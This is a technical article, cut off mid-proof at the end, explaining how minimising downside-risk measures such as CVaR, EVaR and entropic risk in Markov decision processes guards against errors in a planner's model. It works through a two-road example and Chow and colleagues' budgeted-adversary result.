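# Minimising downside risk as protection against errors in a decision-making system's model

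## Planning with a model that may be wrong

Automated planning under uncertainty combines a model, which gives the probability of each consequence of an action, with an optimisation procedure, which searches for the actions with the lowest predicted loss. Stock control, robot navigation and the choice of medical treatments can all be planned this way. The model never matches the world exactly, so the plan with the lowest predicted loss may lead to a large loss in practice. One proposed protection is to minimise downside risk, the loss in the bad outcomes, instead of the average loss. This is clearly useful against bad luck, but it is less obvious whether it also helps when the model is wrong. Researchers in operations research, mathematical finance and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from the results of its actions) have studied this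 question.

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (where a vehicle is, how much stock is on the shelf), a set of actions, a cost for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state after each action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history so far, but the simplest kind, a stationary policy, depends only on the current state.

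Running a policy produces a stream of costs C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. The total discounted cost is

C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its face value. Because the transitions are random, this total is itself a random quantity, a point that Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, asks readers to keep in mind. (The notes maximise rewards; a change of sign turns them into costs.) To rank policies, a planner needs one number for each, and the usual choice is the expected cost: the average of the total over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities.

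Expected cost owes much of its popularity to the ease of computing it. The least expected cost V(s) from a state s satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = min over actions a of [ cost(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The best action in each state is the one with the smallest sum of immediate cost and discounted expected cost from the next state onward. Applying the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly to any initial guess for V gives a sequence that converges to the unique solution. Grand-Clément proves that in a finite MDP with this discounted objective, some stationary policy does at least as well as any policy that uses past states and actions.

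### Two roads

A planner must choose once between two roads. The short road costs 10 on a normal day and 100 after an accident, and the long road always costs 16. In the planner's model, the probability of an accident is 0.05, so the short road's expected cost is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5, which is 1.5 less than the long road's.

Now let the accident probability be p. The short road's expected cost is 10 + 90p, which exceeds the other road's 16 when p is above 6/90, or about 0.067. If the true probability is 0.08, the short road's expected cost is 17.2, and an error of three percentage points in the accident probability has led the planner to pick the worse road.

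The 0.05 might have come from five accidents in 100 recorded trips. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) build a model this way in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*. They estimate the probability of moving from state i to state j by dividing the number of recorded moves from i to j by the number of all recorded moves out of i, and they call the result the nominal model. The term also suits a simulator or an expert's guess, because the nominal model is whichever model the system plans with. Model error is any difference between that model and the true environment.

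### How small errors grow

Errors in transition probabilities compound over many steps. For a fixed stationary policy with transition matrix P, discount factor γ and a vector c of expected one-step costs, the expected total cost from each state is (I − γP)⁻¹c. This total is linear in c, so if P is exact and the estimates of c are right on average, the estimated total is also right on average. But the total is not linear in P. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) point out in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* that, as a result, errors in P bias the estimate even when they average out to zero, and a small error in P can become a large one in the total, especially when γ is close to one.

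Suppose a broken machine costs 1 per day until someone repairs it, and it stays broken from one day to the next with probability p. With discount factor γ, the expected discounted total is 1/(1 − γp). If γ = 0.99, raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the total by about 50%, from 33.6 to 50.3. If γ = 0.5, the same change increases it by only about 1%, from 1.96 to 1.98.

Mannor and colleagues also measured the effect on real records from a mail-order firm with about 1.72 million customers. The firm had to decide which customers to send each catalogue. The researchers sorted customers into 64 states by how recently, how often and how expensively they had bought. They then split the records into segments, fitted a separate model to each, and computed the long-run profit of the same mailing policy under every model. According to the 2004 paper, the standard deviation of these estimates was 6.4%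 of the value computed from all the data when each segment had about 660,000 transactions. With about 16 million transactions per segment, roughly 25 times as many, it was still 2.9%. This is a favourable case, because the firm already used the policy and nobody had selected it for performing well in the model.

### Why the chosen plan disappoints

Selection makes matters worse, even if the model is right on average about every single option. Write c(a) for the true expected cost of plan a and ĉ(a) for the model's estimate, and suppose each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero. Let a\* be the plan that is truly best and â the plan with the lowest estimate. By the choice of â, ĉ(â) can never exceed ĉ(a\*). Averaging over all the datasets that the planner might have received gives

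E[ĉ(â)] ≤ E[ĉ(a\*)] = c(a\*) ≤ E[c(â)]

On average, then, the chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's cost, which is no higher than the chosen plan's real cost. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to reach the same conclusion for decisions that minimise the average cost in a sample.

In the road example, suppose the true accident probability is 0.08, so that the long road is the right choice, and the planner estimates p from 100 recorded trips. The short road has the lower predicted cost whenever the records show six accidents or fewer, which happens with probability 0.30. When the records overstate the accident rate, the planner takes the long road, incurs exactly the cost of 16 it expected, and never discovers the error. The errors in the estimate average out to zero, but only underestimates lead the planner to take the short road.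 Averaged over all possible records, the predicted cost is 15.53 and the real cost is 16.36, whereas a planner with the true model would predict and incur a cost of 16.

Only 0.36 of the 0.83 gap between the predicted and actual results is a loss from taking the wrong road. The rest comes from an overly optimistic forecast. This distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because adding the same safety margin to every forecast would make the forecasts more realistic but would not change the choice of road.

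Decision analysts have known this pattern for decades. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces it through studies of auctions, where it is called the winner's curse, and of management, where it is called "post-decision surprise" or, in Smith and Winkler's term, "the optimizer's curse". Their example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options, each with a true value of zero and an independent, unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is overestimated by that much on average, although choosing it does no harm because the options are equally good. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than their article first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to that article, raised it from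 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07, and the choice is right 98% of the time.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) argues that better statistics often do not solve this problem, even if one fits an accurate model and evaluates the chosen policy with a second model fitted to fresh data. The paper simulates the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting that closely matches a published study, but in which no assignment could improve expected employment over a random one. The usual method, which scores a policy with a fitted model, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%.

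Fresh data removes the curse only if the model's predictions are unbiased, and Bastani and colleagues give two reasons why they seldom are. A simple model has the wrong form, which more data can't fix. A flexible model needs regularisation, a deliberate pull towards cautious estimates that stops it from fitting noise but distorts predictions most where data are thin. Either bias may be barely noticeable on the historical data and still grow large once a new policy changes which decisions people make. The simulation shows that a large predicted gain can appear where the true gain is zero. It does not show that real refugee matching fails, and the team behind one of the matching algorithms has since responded with estimates that don't use a fitted model. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, 53 relied on a fitted model to estimate them.

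Sequential problems give the optimiser far more room to exploit a model's errors, since a policy can steer towards whole regions of the state space. Rigter's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), describes this problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a system must learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. If the system simply fits a model and optimises a policy inside it, the policy drifts into areas that the data never covered, where the model is inaccurate.

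### Chance and ignorance

Two different things can make the short road cost more than 14.5. There may be an accident today, which can happen even if 0.05 is exactly right. Or 0.05 may be the wrong number. Outcome randomness is the chance that remains when the model is perfect; engineers and statisticians also call it aleatoric uncertainty. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is not knowing which model is right. More records can narrow the doubt about p, but no quantity of records will tell the driver whether today is the day. (Model error is a different thing again. A planner may be quite certain of a wrong model.)

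Mannor and colleagues separate outcome randomness from model uncertainty by experiment. Outcome randomness is how much the totals vary when the same policy is run many times in a fixed model. Model uncertainty is how much the predicted averages vary when a separate model is fitted to each of many datasets. In the catalogue business, whether a particular customer buys is outcome randomness, which averages out over 1.72 million customers. The purchase probability that the firm estimated from its records is subject to model uncertainty. An error in that estimate does not average out, because it affects the forecast for every customer in the same state.

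Expected cost reflects neither variability nor errors in the model. A road that always cost 14.5 would have the same expected cost as the short road. So would a short road whose accident probability might equally well be 0.02 or 0.08, since the two average to 0.05. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) starts from these two problems. The classic response to variability is risk aversion, which keeps the nominal model and judges a plan by its bad outcomes. The classic response to modelling errors is robustness, which judges a plan by its expected cost under the worst model in a set of plausible ones. An MDP with such a set is called a robust MDP.

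In the two-road example, caution about outcomes and doubt about the model can lead to the same choice. A driver who dreads paying 100 takes the long road, and so, for a different reason, does a driver who thinks p might be 0.08. The cautious driver works from one model, while the doubtful driver must first say which other models are plausible, and often nobody knows. Chow and colleagues prove that minimising one measure of downside risk, conditional value-at-risk (the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes), also protects against model errors within a definite limit. When does minimising downside risk under a single, possibly wrong model protect a plan against that model's errors, and against which of them?

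## Measures of downside risk and the worst case behind each

A risk measure turns a random cost Z into a single number, and expected cost is the simplest example. Other risk measures differ in which outcomes they count as bad and how heavily they weight those outcomes. Only some offer any protection against a wrong model.

In the two-road example, the short road averages 14.5 (10 normally, 100 with probability 0.05) and the long road is always 16. Every common measure except variance leaves a certain outcome at its own value, so the long road stays at 16, and such a measure changes the driver's choice only if it adds more than 1.5 to the short road's average.

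### Variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(Z) = E[(Z − E[Z])²]

The short road's variance is 384.75, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19.6. Because variance squares each cost's distance from the average, a cost below the average raises it as much as one equally far above. A third road that normally costs 19 but pays the driver 71 on one trip in twenty would have the same average cost as the short road, 14.5, and the same variance. Its worst outcome, however, would be a cost of 19, compared with 100 on the short road.

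Planners who use variance usually minimise E[Z] + λ·Var(Z), where λ sets the weight on variability. This can lead to absurd choices. With λ = 0.25, the short road scores about 110.7 and a road that always costs 100 scores 100, so the planner chooses the second road even though the short road never costs more than 100.

The choice of measure matters much less when costs follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) proves that, for investment portfolios with normally distributed losses, minimising variance, value-at-risk or conditional value-at-risk selects the same portfolio, provided that α is at most 0.5 and the investor's minimum required return is a binding constraint. For such losses, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk each equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (1.64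 and 2.06 respectively at α = 0.05). The costs of a plan with rare, expensive accidents are far from normally distributed, so minimising different measures can select different plans.

### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the smallest cost that Z exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min{ z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }

Notation varies between papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev use a level β equal to 1 − α, so their β = 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05. Chow and colleagues describe VaR as the 1 − α quantile but print the formula for the α quantile.

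At α = 0.1, the short road's VaR is 10, because the probability of a cost above 10 is only 0.05. It would still be 10 if an accident had a cost of a million, because VaR marks where the tail begins and doesn't measure how bad the tail is. Here VaR is even lower than the average cost of 14.5 in the planner's model, so a driver who minimised VaR at this level would take the short road with more confidence than one who minimised the average. If α falls just below 0.05, VaR jumps from 10 to 100.

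Adding the VaRs of separate costs can also understate the total risk. Suppose a firm sends two vans along the short road and their accidents are independent. At α = 0.08 each van has a VaR of 10, so the two VaRs sum to 20. But the probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975, which is above 0.08, so the VaR of the firm's total cost is 110. Rockafellar and Uryasev also point out that VaR computed from a list of scenarios can have many local minima, which makes it hard to find the best plan.

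### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It is also called expected shortfall, mean excess loss or tail VaR. For the short road at α = 0.1, the worst tenth is all the accidents, which have probability 0.05, and enough ordinary days to make up the other 0.05, so the CVaR is (0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = 55. The road with the occasional prize has a CVaR of 19 at the same level.

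CVaR equals the expected cost given that the cost is at least VaR when the distribution is continuous, but not when a single value with positive probability lies at VaR. On the short road, VaR is 10 and every outcome costs at least 10, so this conditional average covers the entire distribution and equals 14.5. Counting only costs strictly above 10 gives 100. Neither number is the average over the worst tenth. If α moves from 0.0501 to 0.0499, the conditional average jumps from 14.5 to 100, while CVaR moves from 99.8 to 100.

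The remedy is to count only as much of the lump as the tail needs. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* does this with a correction term. In terms of costs, with v = VaR_α(Z), the formula is

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) · E[Z · 1{Z ≥ v}] + (1 − P(Z ≥ v)/α) · v

where 1{Z ≥ v} equals one when the cost is at least v and zero otherwise. For the short road this is 145 − 90 = 55. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compare several definitions that agree for continuous losses and find that some of them lose desirable properties when the distribution has jumps. The two vans show how. At α = 0.08, the plain conditional average is 14.5 for each van but 112.3 for their total. The corrected CVaR is 66.25 for each van and 112.8 for the total, so pooling the two no longer appears to create risk out of nothing. This matters for planning because a run of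 fixed length through an MDP with finitely many states, actions and possible costs has only finitely many possible total costs. Its cost distribution consists entirely of lumps.

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that requires neither the tail nor VaR in advance:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + (1/α) · E[(Z − w)⁺] }

Here (Z − w)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold w, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. Raising w slightly adds that amount to the first term and takes P(Z > w)/α times as much off the second. Raising w therefore pays as long as the probability of exceeding it is greater than α, and stops paying at VaR. For the short road at α = 0.1, the expression is 145 at w = 0, 55 at w = 10, 75 at w = 50 and 100 at w = 100. The minimum is at 10, which is VaR, and its value is CVaR. Whenever α is at least 0.05, the same calculation gives

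CVaR_α(short road) = 10 + 4.5/α

and for smaller α the result is 100.

The formula lets a planner minimise over the plan and the threshold together, without knowing in advance which outcomes will make up the plan's tail. With N simulated costs z₁, …, z_N, the expectation becomes an average, and the planner minimises w + Σ(z_k − w)⁺/(αN). If each z_k and the constraints are linear in the decision, this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that the loss distribution has no jumps. Their sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to discrete distributions.

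CVaR has a weakness too, since improvements outside the tail don't change it. At α = 0.05, the short road's CVaR is 100 whether the loss on an ordinary day is 10 or 90.

### Entropic risk and entropic value-at-risk

Entropic risk takes every outcome into account but gives high costs much more weight. It applies an exponential to the cost, averages, and then takes a logarithm to return to the original units:

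ER_θ(Z) = (1/θ) · log E[exp(θZ)]

The parameter θ > 0 sets the degree of caution. As θ approaches zero, entropic risk approaches expected cost, and as θ grows, it approaches the highest possible cost. For small θ it is roughly E[Z] + (θ/2)·Var(Z), but unlike variance it distinguishes good surprises from bad ones. With θ = 0.01, the short road's entropic risk is

100 × log(0.95 × e^0.1 + 0.05 × e^1) ≈ 17.04

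whereas the road with the occasional prize, which has the same mean and variance, scores 15.99. The short road is level with the long road at a θ of about 0.0065, and any greater caution sends the driver along the long road.

CVaR and entropic risk are both optimized certainty equivalents. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses this family of measures, which for a loss Z take the form of a minimum over t of t + E[g(Z − t)], where g penalises excess cost. Setting g(u) = u⁺/α gives CVaR, and setting g(u) = (e^(θu) − 1)/θ gives entropic risk. CVaR's penalty is zero below the threshold t and rises linearly above it, while the entropic penalty curves upwards everywhere.

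One drawback of entropic risk is that θ is hard to interpret. It has units (one over the unit of cost), so a planner who switches from pounds to pence must divide θ by 100 to keep the same preferences. Entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, replaces it with a level α between 0 and 1. Ahmadi-Javid introduced the measure in 2012, in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, as the tightest upper bound on VaR that one can obtain from Chernoff's inequality. That inequality limits the probability of a high cost:

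P(Z ≥ z) ≤ e^(−θz) · E[exp(θZ)] for every θ > 0

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for z gives a cost that Z reaches or exceeds with probability at most α. Each θ gives a different bound, and EVaR is the lowest of them:

EVaR_α(Z) = inf over θ > 0 of { ER_θ(Z) + (1/θ) · log(1/α) }

For the short road at α = 0.1, EVaR is about 89.7, well above the CVaR of 55. EVaR is never below CVaR at the same α, and expressing each measure as a worst case shows why.

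EVaR also responds to a wider range of changes than VaR and CVaR. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, report that it is strictly monotone for all continuous distributions, meaning that if one cost never exceeds another and is sometimes lower, its EVaR is lower too. VaR and CVaR lack this property, and EVaR can lose it when the distribution has lumps. For example, at α = 0.05 the short road's EVaR and CVaR are both 100, whatever an ordinary day costs.

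### Four axioms

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". For costs X and Y and a measure ρ, the properties are as follows.

- Monotonicity: if X never costs more than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost c adds exactly c to the risk, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
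- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by λ ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by λ, so ρ(λX) = λρ(X).
- Subadditivity: the risk of a total is at most the total of the risks, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Some texts, including Grand-Clément's notes, replace subadditivity with convexity (or concavity, for rewards). Convexity means that the risk of a weighted average of two costs is at most the same weighted average of their risks. Subadditivity and convexity are equivalent when the risk measure is positively homogeneous.

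Expected cost, CVaR and EVaR satisfy all four axioms. VaR fails subadditivity, as in the example of the two vans. Variance fails all four. It violates monotonicity because a road that always costs 100 has zero variance, less than a cheaper road whose cost varies. It violates translation invariance because adding a toll that everyone must pay leaves it unchanged. Doubling all costs quadruples it, which violates positive homogeneity and subadditivity.

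Entropic risk satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance but not positive homogeneity. With θ = 0.01, doubling the short road's costs raises its entropic risk from 17.0 to 42.5, which is more than double. The same example shows that subadditivity fails, because a doubled cost is the sum of two identical costs. Entropic risk is still convex, which makes it a "convex risk measure", the standard name for a measure with monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023, *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*). A loss twice as large can be more than twice as bad, for example if it bankrupts the firm, so failing positive homogeneity is not obviously a defect.

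Banks and their regulators care about these properties. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) describes coherent measures such as CVaR as gold standards in banking regulation. Coherence matters for a different reason to a planner with an imperfect model.

### From caution to a worst case

Write P for the nominal distribution over outcomes and Q for some alternative. If there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent risk measure has the form

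ρ(Z) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[Z]

where 𝒬 is a fixed set of distributions and E_Q is the expected cost under Q. This is the dual representation, and Grand-Clément's notes call 𝒬 the risk envelope. It is as if an imaginary adversary could replace the nominal distribution with any member of 𝒬 and chose the most expensive one. Minimising a coherent measure therefore means choosing the plan with the lowest worst-case expected cost, which is what a robust planner does. If the true distribution of the plan's outcomes lies in 𝒬, the plan's true expected cost cannot exceed ρ(Z).

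Any such maximum is coherent. Each expectation E_Q rises when costs rise, shifts by c when costs shift by c, and scales with them, and taking a maximum preserves all three properties. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, because choosing the worst distribution separately for each cost gives a total at least as large as using one distribution for both. The converse, that every coherent measure arises in this way, is the harder half of the theorem.

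For CVaR, the adversary can choose any Q that keeps the likelihood ratio, an outcome's probability under Q divided by its probability under P, at or below 1/α for every outcome. At α = 0.1, no outcome can become more than ten times as likely, but outcomes can become less likely or even impossible.

The proof for finitely many outcomes is short. Let outcome i have cost z_i and nominal probability p_i, and let the adversary choose probabilities q_i that sum to one, with 0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i/α. For any threshold w,

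Σ q_i z_i = w + Σ q_i (z_i − w) ≤ w + Σ q_i (z_i − w)⁺ ≤ w + (1/α) Σ p_i (z_i − w)⁺

The first inequality holds because replacing negative terms with zero cannot lower a sum, and the second because q_i is at most p_i/α. The right-hand side is the expression minimised in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, so no permitted distribution has an expected cost above CVaR.

It remains to find a permitted distribution that reaches CVaR. If α = 1, the limits force q_i = p_i and both sides equal the plain average. For α < 1, let v be VaR and have the adversary do the following:

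1. Give every outcome that costs more than v its maximum probability, p_i/α.
2. Give every outcome that costs less than v probability zero.
3. Spread the remaining probability over the outcomes that cost exactly v, in proportion to their nominal probabilities.

No q_i exceeds its limit, because P(Z > v) ≤ α ≤ P(Z ≥ v) by the definition of VaR. When w = v, outcomes with cost below v have q_i = 0, so dropping their negative terms changes nothing and the first inequality becomes an equality. Outcomes with cost above v have q_i = p_i/α, and all the others contribute zero to both of the last two sums, so the second inequality is also an equality. The adversary's expected cost therefore equals CVaR, which completes the proof. The third step also gives the lump its proper share of the tail.

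On the short road, the adversary can raise the accident probability from 0.05 to 0.05/α, or to 1 if α is below 0.05. At α = 0.1 the limit is 0.5, so the worst-case expected cost is 10 + 90 × 0.5, which is again 55. This exceeds the long road's cost of 16, so the driver takes the long road. At α = 0.75 the adversary can raise the probability only to 0.067, where the two roads have equal expected costs, and the CVaR of the short road is exactly 16. A driver with any α below 0.75 takes the long road. That is the right choice if the true accident probability is 0.08, although the long road costs 1.5 more per trip in the nominal model.

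The driver's guarantee covers a range of models set by α rather than by the data. If the estimate of 0.05 came from five accidents in 100 trips, an accident probability of 0.5 would be implausible, but a driver who chooses α = 0.1 out of a dislike of bad outcomes still prepares for it.

### Measuring the adversary's power with KL divergence

EVaR limits the adversary in a different way. Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far Q departs from P:

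KL(Q‖P) = Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i)

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of Q to P. It is zero when Q and P are identical, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that P rules out. EVaR at level α is the largest expected cost over all distributions Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/α). These distributions form a "ball" around the nominal distribution P, although KL divergence is not a true distance because KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q) generally differ.

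EVaR is never below CVaR, because every distribution that CVaR permits is also in EVaR's ball. If no likelihood ratio exceeds 1/α, the average logarithm of the ratio cannot exceed log(1/α). For the short road at α = 0.1, the limit on KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.30. Raising the accident probability to 0.5, CVaR's worst case, gives a KL divergence of only 0.83. Under EVaR, the adversary can raise the probability further, to about 0.885, which gives the EVaR of 89.7. The short road's EVaR equals the long road's at an α of about 0.997, so a value of α that makes choices under CVaR almost risk-neutral can make choices under EVaR clearly risk-averse. Someone who switches from one measure to the other should not keep the same α.

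The two limits also rank errors differently. Suppose that an accident has a nominal probability of 0.001 and a true probability of 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 10, so CVaR needs an α of 0.1 or less to cover the error. The KL divergence is only 0.014, because such a rare event contributes little to the average, and EVaR covers the error at any α up to about 0.986. Now take a common event whose probability is really 0.6 instead of 0.3. CVaR covers this error at α = 0.5, a much milder level than before, while EVaR needs a stricter one, about 0.825. For a planner who worries about badly underestimated rare disasters, a mild EVaR goes further than a mild CVaR. (At the same α, EVaR always covers at least as much.)

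Entropic risk sets no limit at all. The adversary may choose any distribution but pays for departing from the nominal one:

ER_θ(Z) = max over Q of { E_Q[Z] − KL(Q‖P)/θ }

To see why, let Q\* be the tilted distribution that multiplies each p_i by exp(θz_i) and rescales the results to sum to one. Substituting its definition into the KL formula gives, for every Q that is possible under P,

E_Q[Z] − KL(Q‖P)/θ = ER_θ(Z) − KL(Q‖Q\*)/θ

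KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest at Q = Q\*, where it equals ER_θ(Z). On the short road with θ = 0.01, tilting raises the accident probability from 0.05 to about 0.115. The expected cost under the tilted distribution is 20.3 and the penalty is about 3.3. Their difference is the entropic risk, 17.04.

Zhang and colleagues call the sequential version of this idea a soft robust MDP. They consider it useful when nobody can specify the set of plausible models, since a planner can consider every model and penalise the distant ones. The planner must still choose θ, of course, so the difficulty moves without going away. But the resulting guarantee has no cliff edge. Rearranging the formula gives

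E_Q[Z] ≤ ER_θ(Z) + KL(Q‖P)/θ

for every Q. If the true accident probability were 0.2, the short road's expected cost would be 28, and the bound with θ = 0.01 would be about 31. CVaR at α = 0.75 is the worst case over accident probabilities up to 0.067, and the CVaR figure alone gives no bound on the expected cost at 0.2.

No fixed set of distributions can reproduce VaR as a worst-case expectation, because a maximum of expectations is always subadditive and VaR is not. A low VaR also does not limit the expected cost, even when the nominal model is exactly right. For example, the short road's VaR at α = 0.1 is 10, but its true average cost is 14.5.

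CVaR, EVaR and entropic risk share two restrictions. First, the adversary can only reweight outcomes that are possible under the nominal model, so a hazard with a nominal probability of zero stays at zero however small α becomes. Second, the sets contain distributions over final outcomes. In a single decision, such as the choice of road, reweighting outcomes is the same as changing the accident probability, but a plan with many steps has separate transition probabilities at each step. Chow and colleagues extend the CVaR result to such plans by limiting how much the adversary can change these probabilities over the whole run.

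The table lists the models behind each measure, and its last column gives the degree of caution at which the short road stops being the better choice.

| Measure | Set of models | Degree of caution | Short road loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The nominal model P only | None | Never |
| Mean plus λ × variance | No coherent worst case | λ; higher is more cautious | λ ≈ 0.0039 |
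| VaR | None | α; lower is more cautious | Just below α = 0.05 |
| CVaR | Every Q under which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as under P | α; from 1 (average) towards 0 (worst outcome) | α = 0.75 |
| EVaR | Every Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/α) | α; from 1 (average) towards 0 (worst outcome) | α ≈ 0.997 |
| Entropic risk | Every Q, at a penalty of KL(Q‖P)/θ | θ; from near 0 (average) upwards (towards worst outcome) | θ ≈ 0.0065 |

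## Chow and colleagues: tail risk as a limited budget of model errors

In a plan with many steps, CVaR reweights the probabilities of complete runs, but few planners have views about those. They doubt the probabilities of particular transitions, such as how often a machine breaks or a robot slips. In Proposition 1, Chow and colleagues connect these doubts to CVaR by imagining an adversary who alters the transition probabilities at every step, within a fixed budget for the whole run. They claim that the highest expected cost this adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost in the unaltered model. The CVaR is always an upper bound on that expected cost, but the two are equal in general only if the adversary can remember the path so far, which the paper's notation does not allow.

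### A budget for the whole path

Fix a policy and consider a run of T steps from a known starting state. The path consists of the states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T, and its probability in the nominal model is the product of the transition probabilities along it:

P(path) = P₁(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · P₂(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · … · P_T(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})

At each step t, the adversary multiplies these transition probabilities by factors δ_t(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), none of them negative. For each state and action, the new probabilities must still sum to one, so the adversary can make one next state more likely only by making another less likely. The budget η, a number no smaller than one, limits the product of the factors along every path:

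δ₁(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · δ₂(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · … · δ_T(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ≤ η

Write C for the total discounted cost of the run and P̂ for the altered model. Proposition 1 then reads

CVaR_α(C) = max over permitted factors of E_P̂[C], with α = 1/η

At α = 1 the budget is 1, and the adversary can't change any transition probabilities. At α = 0.1 the budget is 10, which along any one path would let the adversary make one transition ten times as likely, double the probabilities of three transitions (2³ = 8), or raise the probabilities of 24 transitions by 10% each (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.85). Chow and colleagues describe this as budgeting for the "number of things that can go wrong".

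This extends the guarantee for single decisions to plans with many steps. If the true transition probabilities differ from the nominal ones by factors that stay within the budget, the policy's true expected cost cannot exceed its CVaR in the nominal model.

The proposition covers runs of finite length, while the paper's planning problem has no last step. Because later costs are discounted, this matters little for long runs. If the cost of each step is at most C_max in absolute value, everything after step T changes the total by at most γ^(T+1) · C_max/(1 − γ), and CVaR changes by no more than that. With γ = 0.95 and T = 200, the change is less than a thousandth of C_max.

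When only one step is uncertain, the adversary's task is the same as in a single decision. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) gives an example at α = 0.1 in which the adversary raises one transition probability from 0.1 to 1.

Two uncertain steps require more planning. Suppose the driver from the two-road example takes the short road on two days, with independent accidents and no discounting. The total cost is 200 with probability 0.0025, 110 with probability 0.095 and 20 otherwise. At α = 0.1 its CVaR is

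(0.0025 × 200 + 0.095 × 110 + 0.0025 × 20) / 0.1 = 110

An adversary with a budget of 10 can reach this figure as follows.

1. On the first day, raise the accident probability from 0.05 to 0.5. The factor is 10 for an accident and 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, for a safe trip.
2. If there was an accident, the budget is gone, so leave the second day's accident probability at 0.05.
3. If the first trip was safe, its factor of 0.53 leaves a budget of 10/0.53, which is 19. Raise the second day's accident probability to 0.95.

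This gives one accident on average over the two days, and an expected cost of 20 + 90 = 110. Setting the accident probability to 0.5 on both days would produce the same average, but two accidents would then have a probability of 0.25, which is 100 times the nominal value and far more than the budget allows. The budget therefore limits how likely the adversary can make two accidents. In this example, that limit doesn't reduce the driver's expected cost, because the adversary can produce the same expected cost by making exactly one accident almost certain.

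### The proof

The proof in the paper's supplement is only a few lines long. It runs as follows.

1. Write the expected cost in the altered model as a sum over paths. The altered probability of a path is its nominal probability times all the factors along it. Calling the product of those factors δ(path) gives E_P̂[C] = Σ P(path) · δ(path) · C(path).
2. Note three properties of δ(path). It is never negative, the budget keeps it at or below η, and its average under the nominal model is one, because the altered path probabilities sum to one.
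3. Replace the maximum over step factors by the maximum over all path weights that have these three properties.
4. Recognise the result as the dual representation of CVaR, with δ(path) as the likelihood ratio and η as its upper limit, 1/α.

Everything except the third line is routine. The first two lines show that any permitted choice of step factors produces a permitted set of path weights, so the adversary cannot exceed the maximum in the fourth line. The worst expected cost is therefore at most CVaR, which is enough for the planner's guarantee. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove the same direction in detail for rewards by multiplying the changes at each step to get the change for the whole history.

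The equality also requires the converse, that every permitted set of path weights splits into permitted step factors. Chow and colleagues give no argument for this.

The converse is true if the factors may depend on the whole path so far and the policy doesn't randomise. Take any permitted path weights ξ(path). For a partial path h_t, meaning everything up to step t, let W(h_t) be the average weight, under the nominal model, of all the complete paths that begin with h_t. Now choose the factors

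δ_t = W(h_t) / W(h_{t−1})

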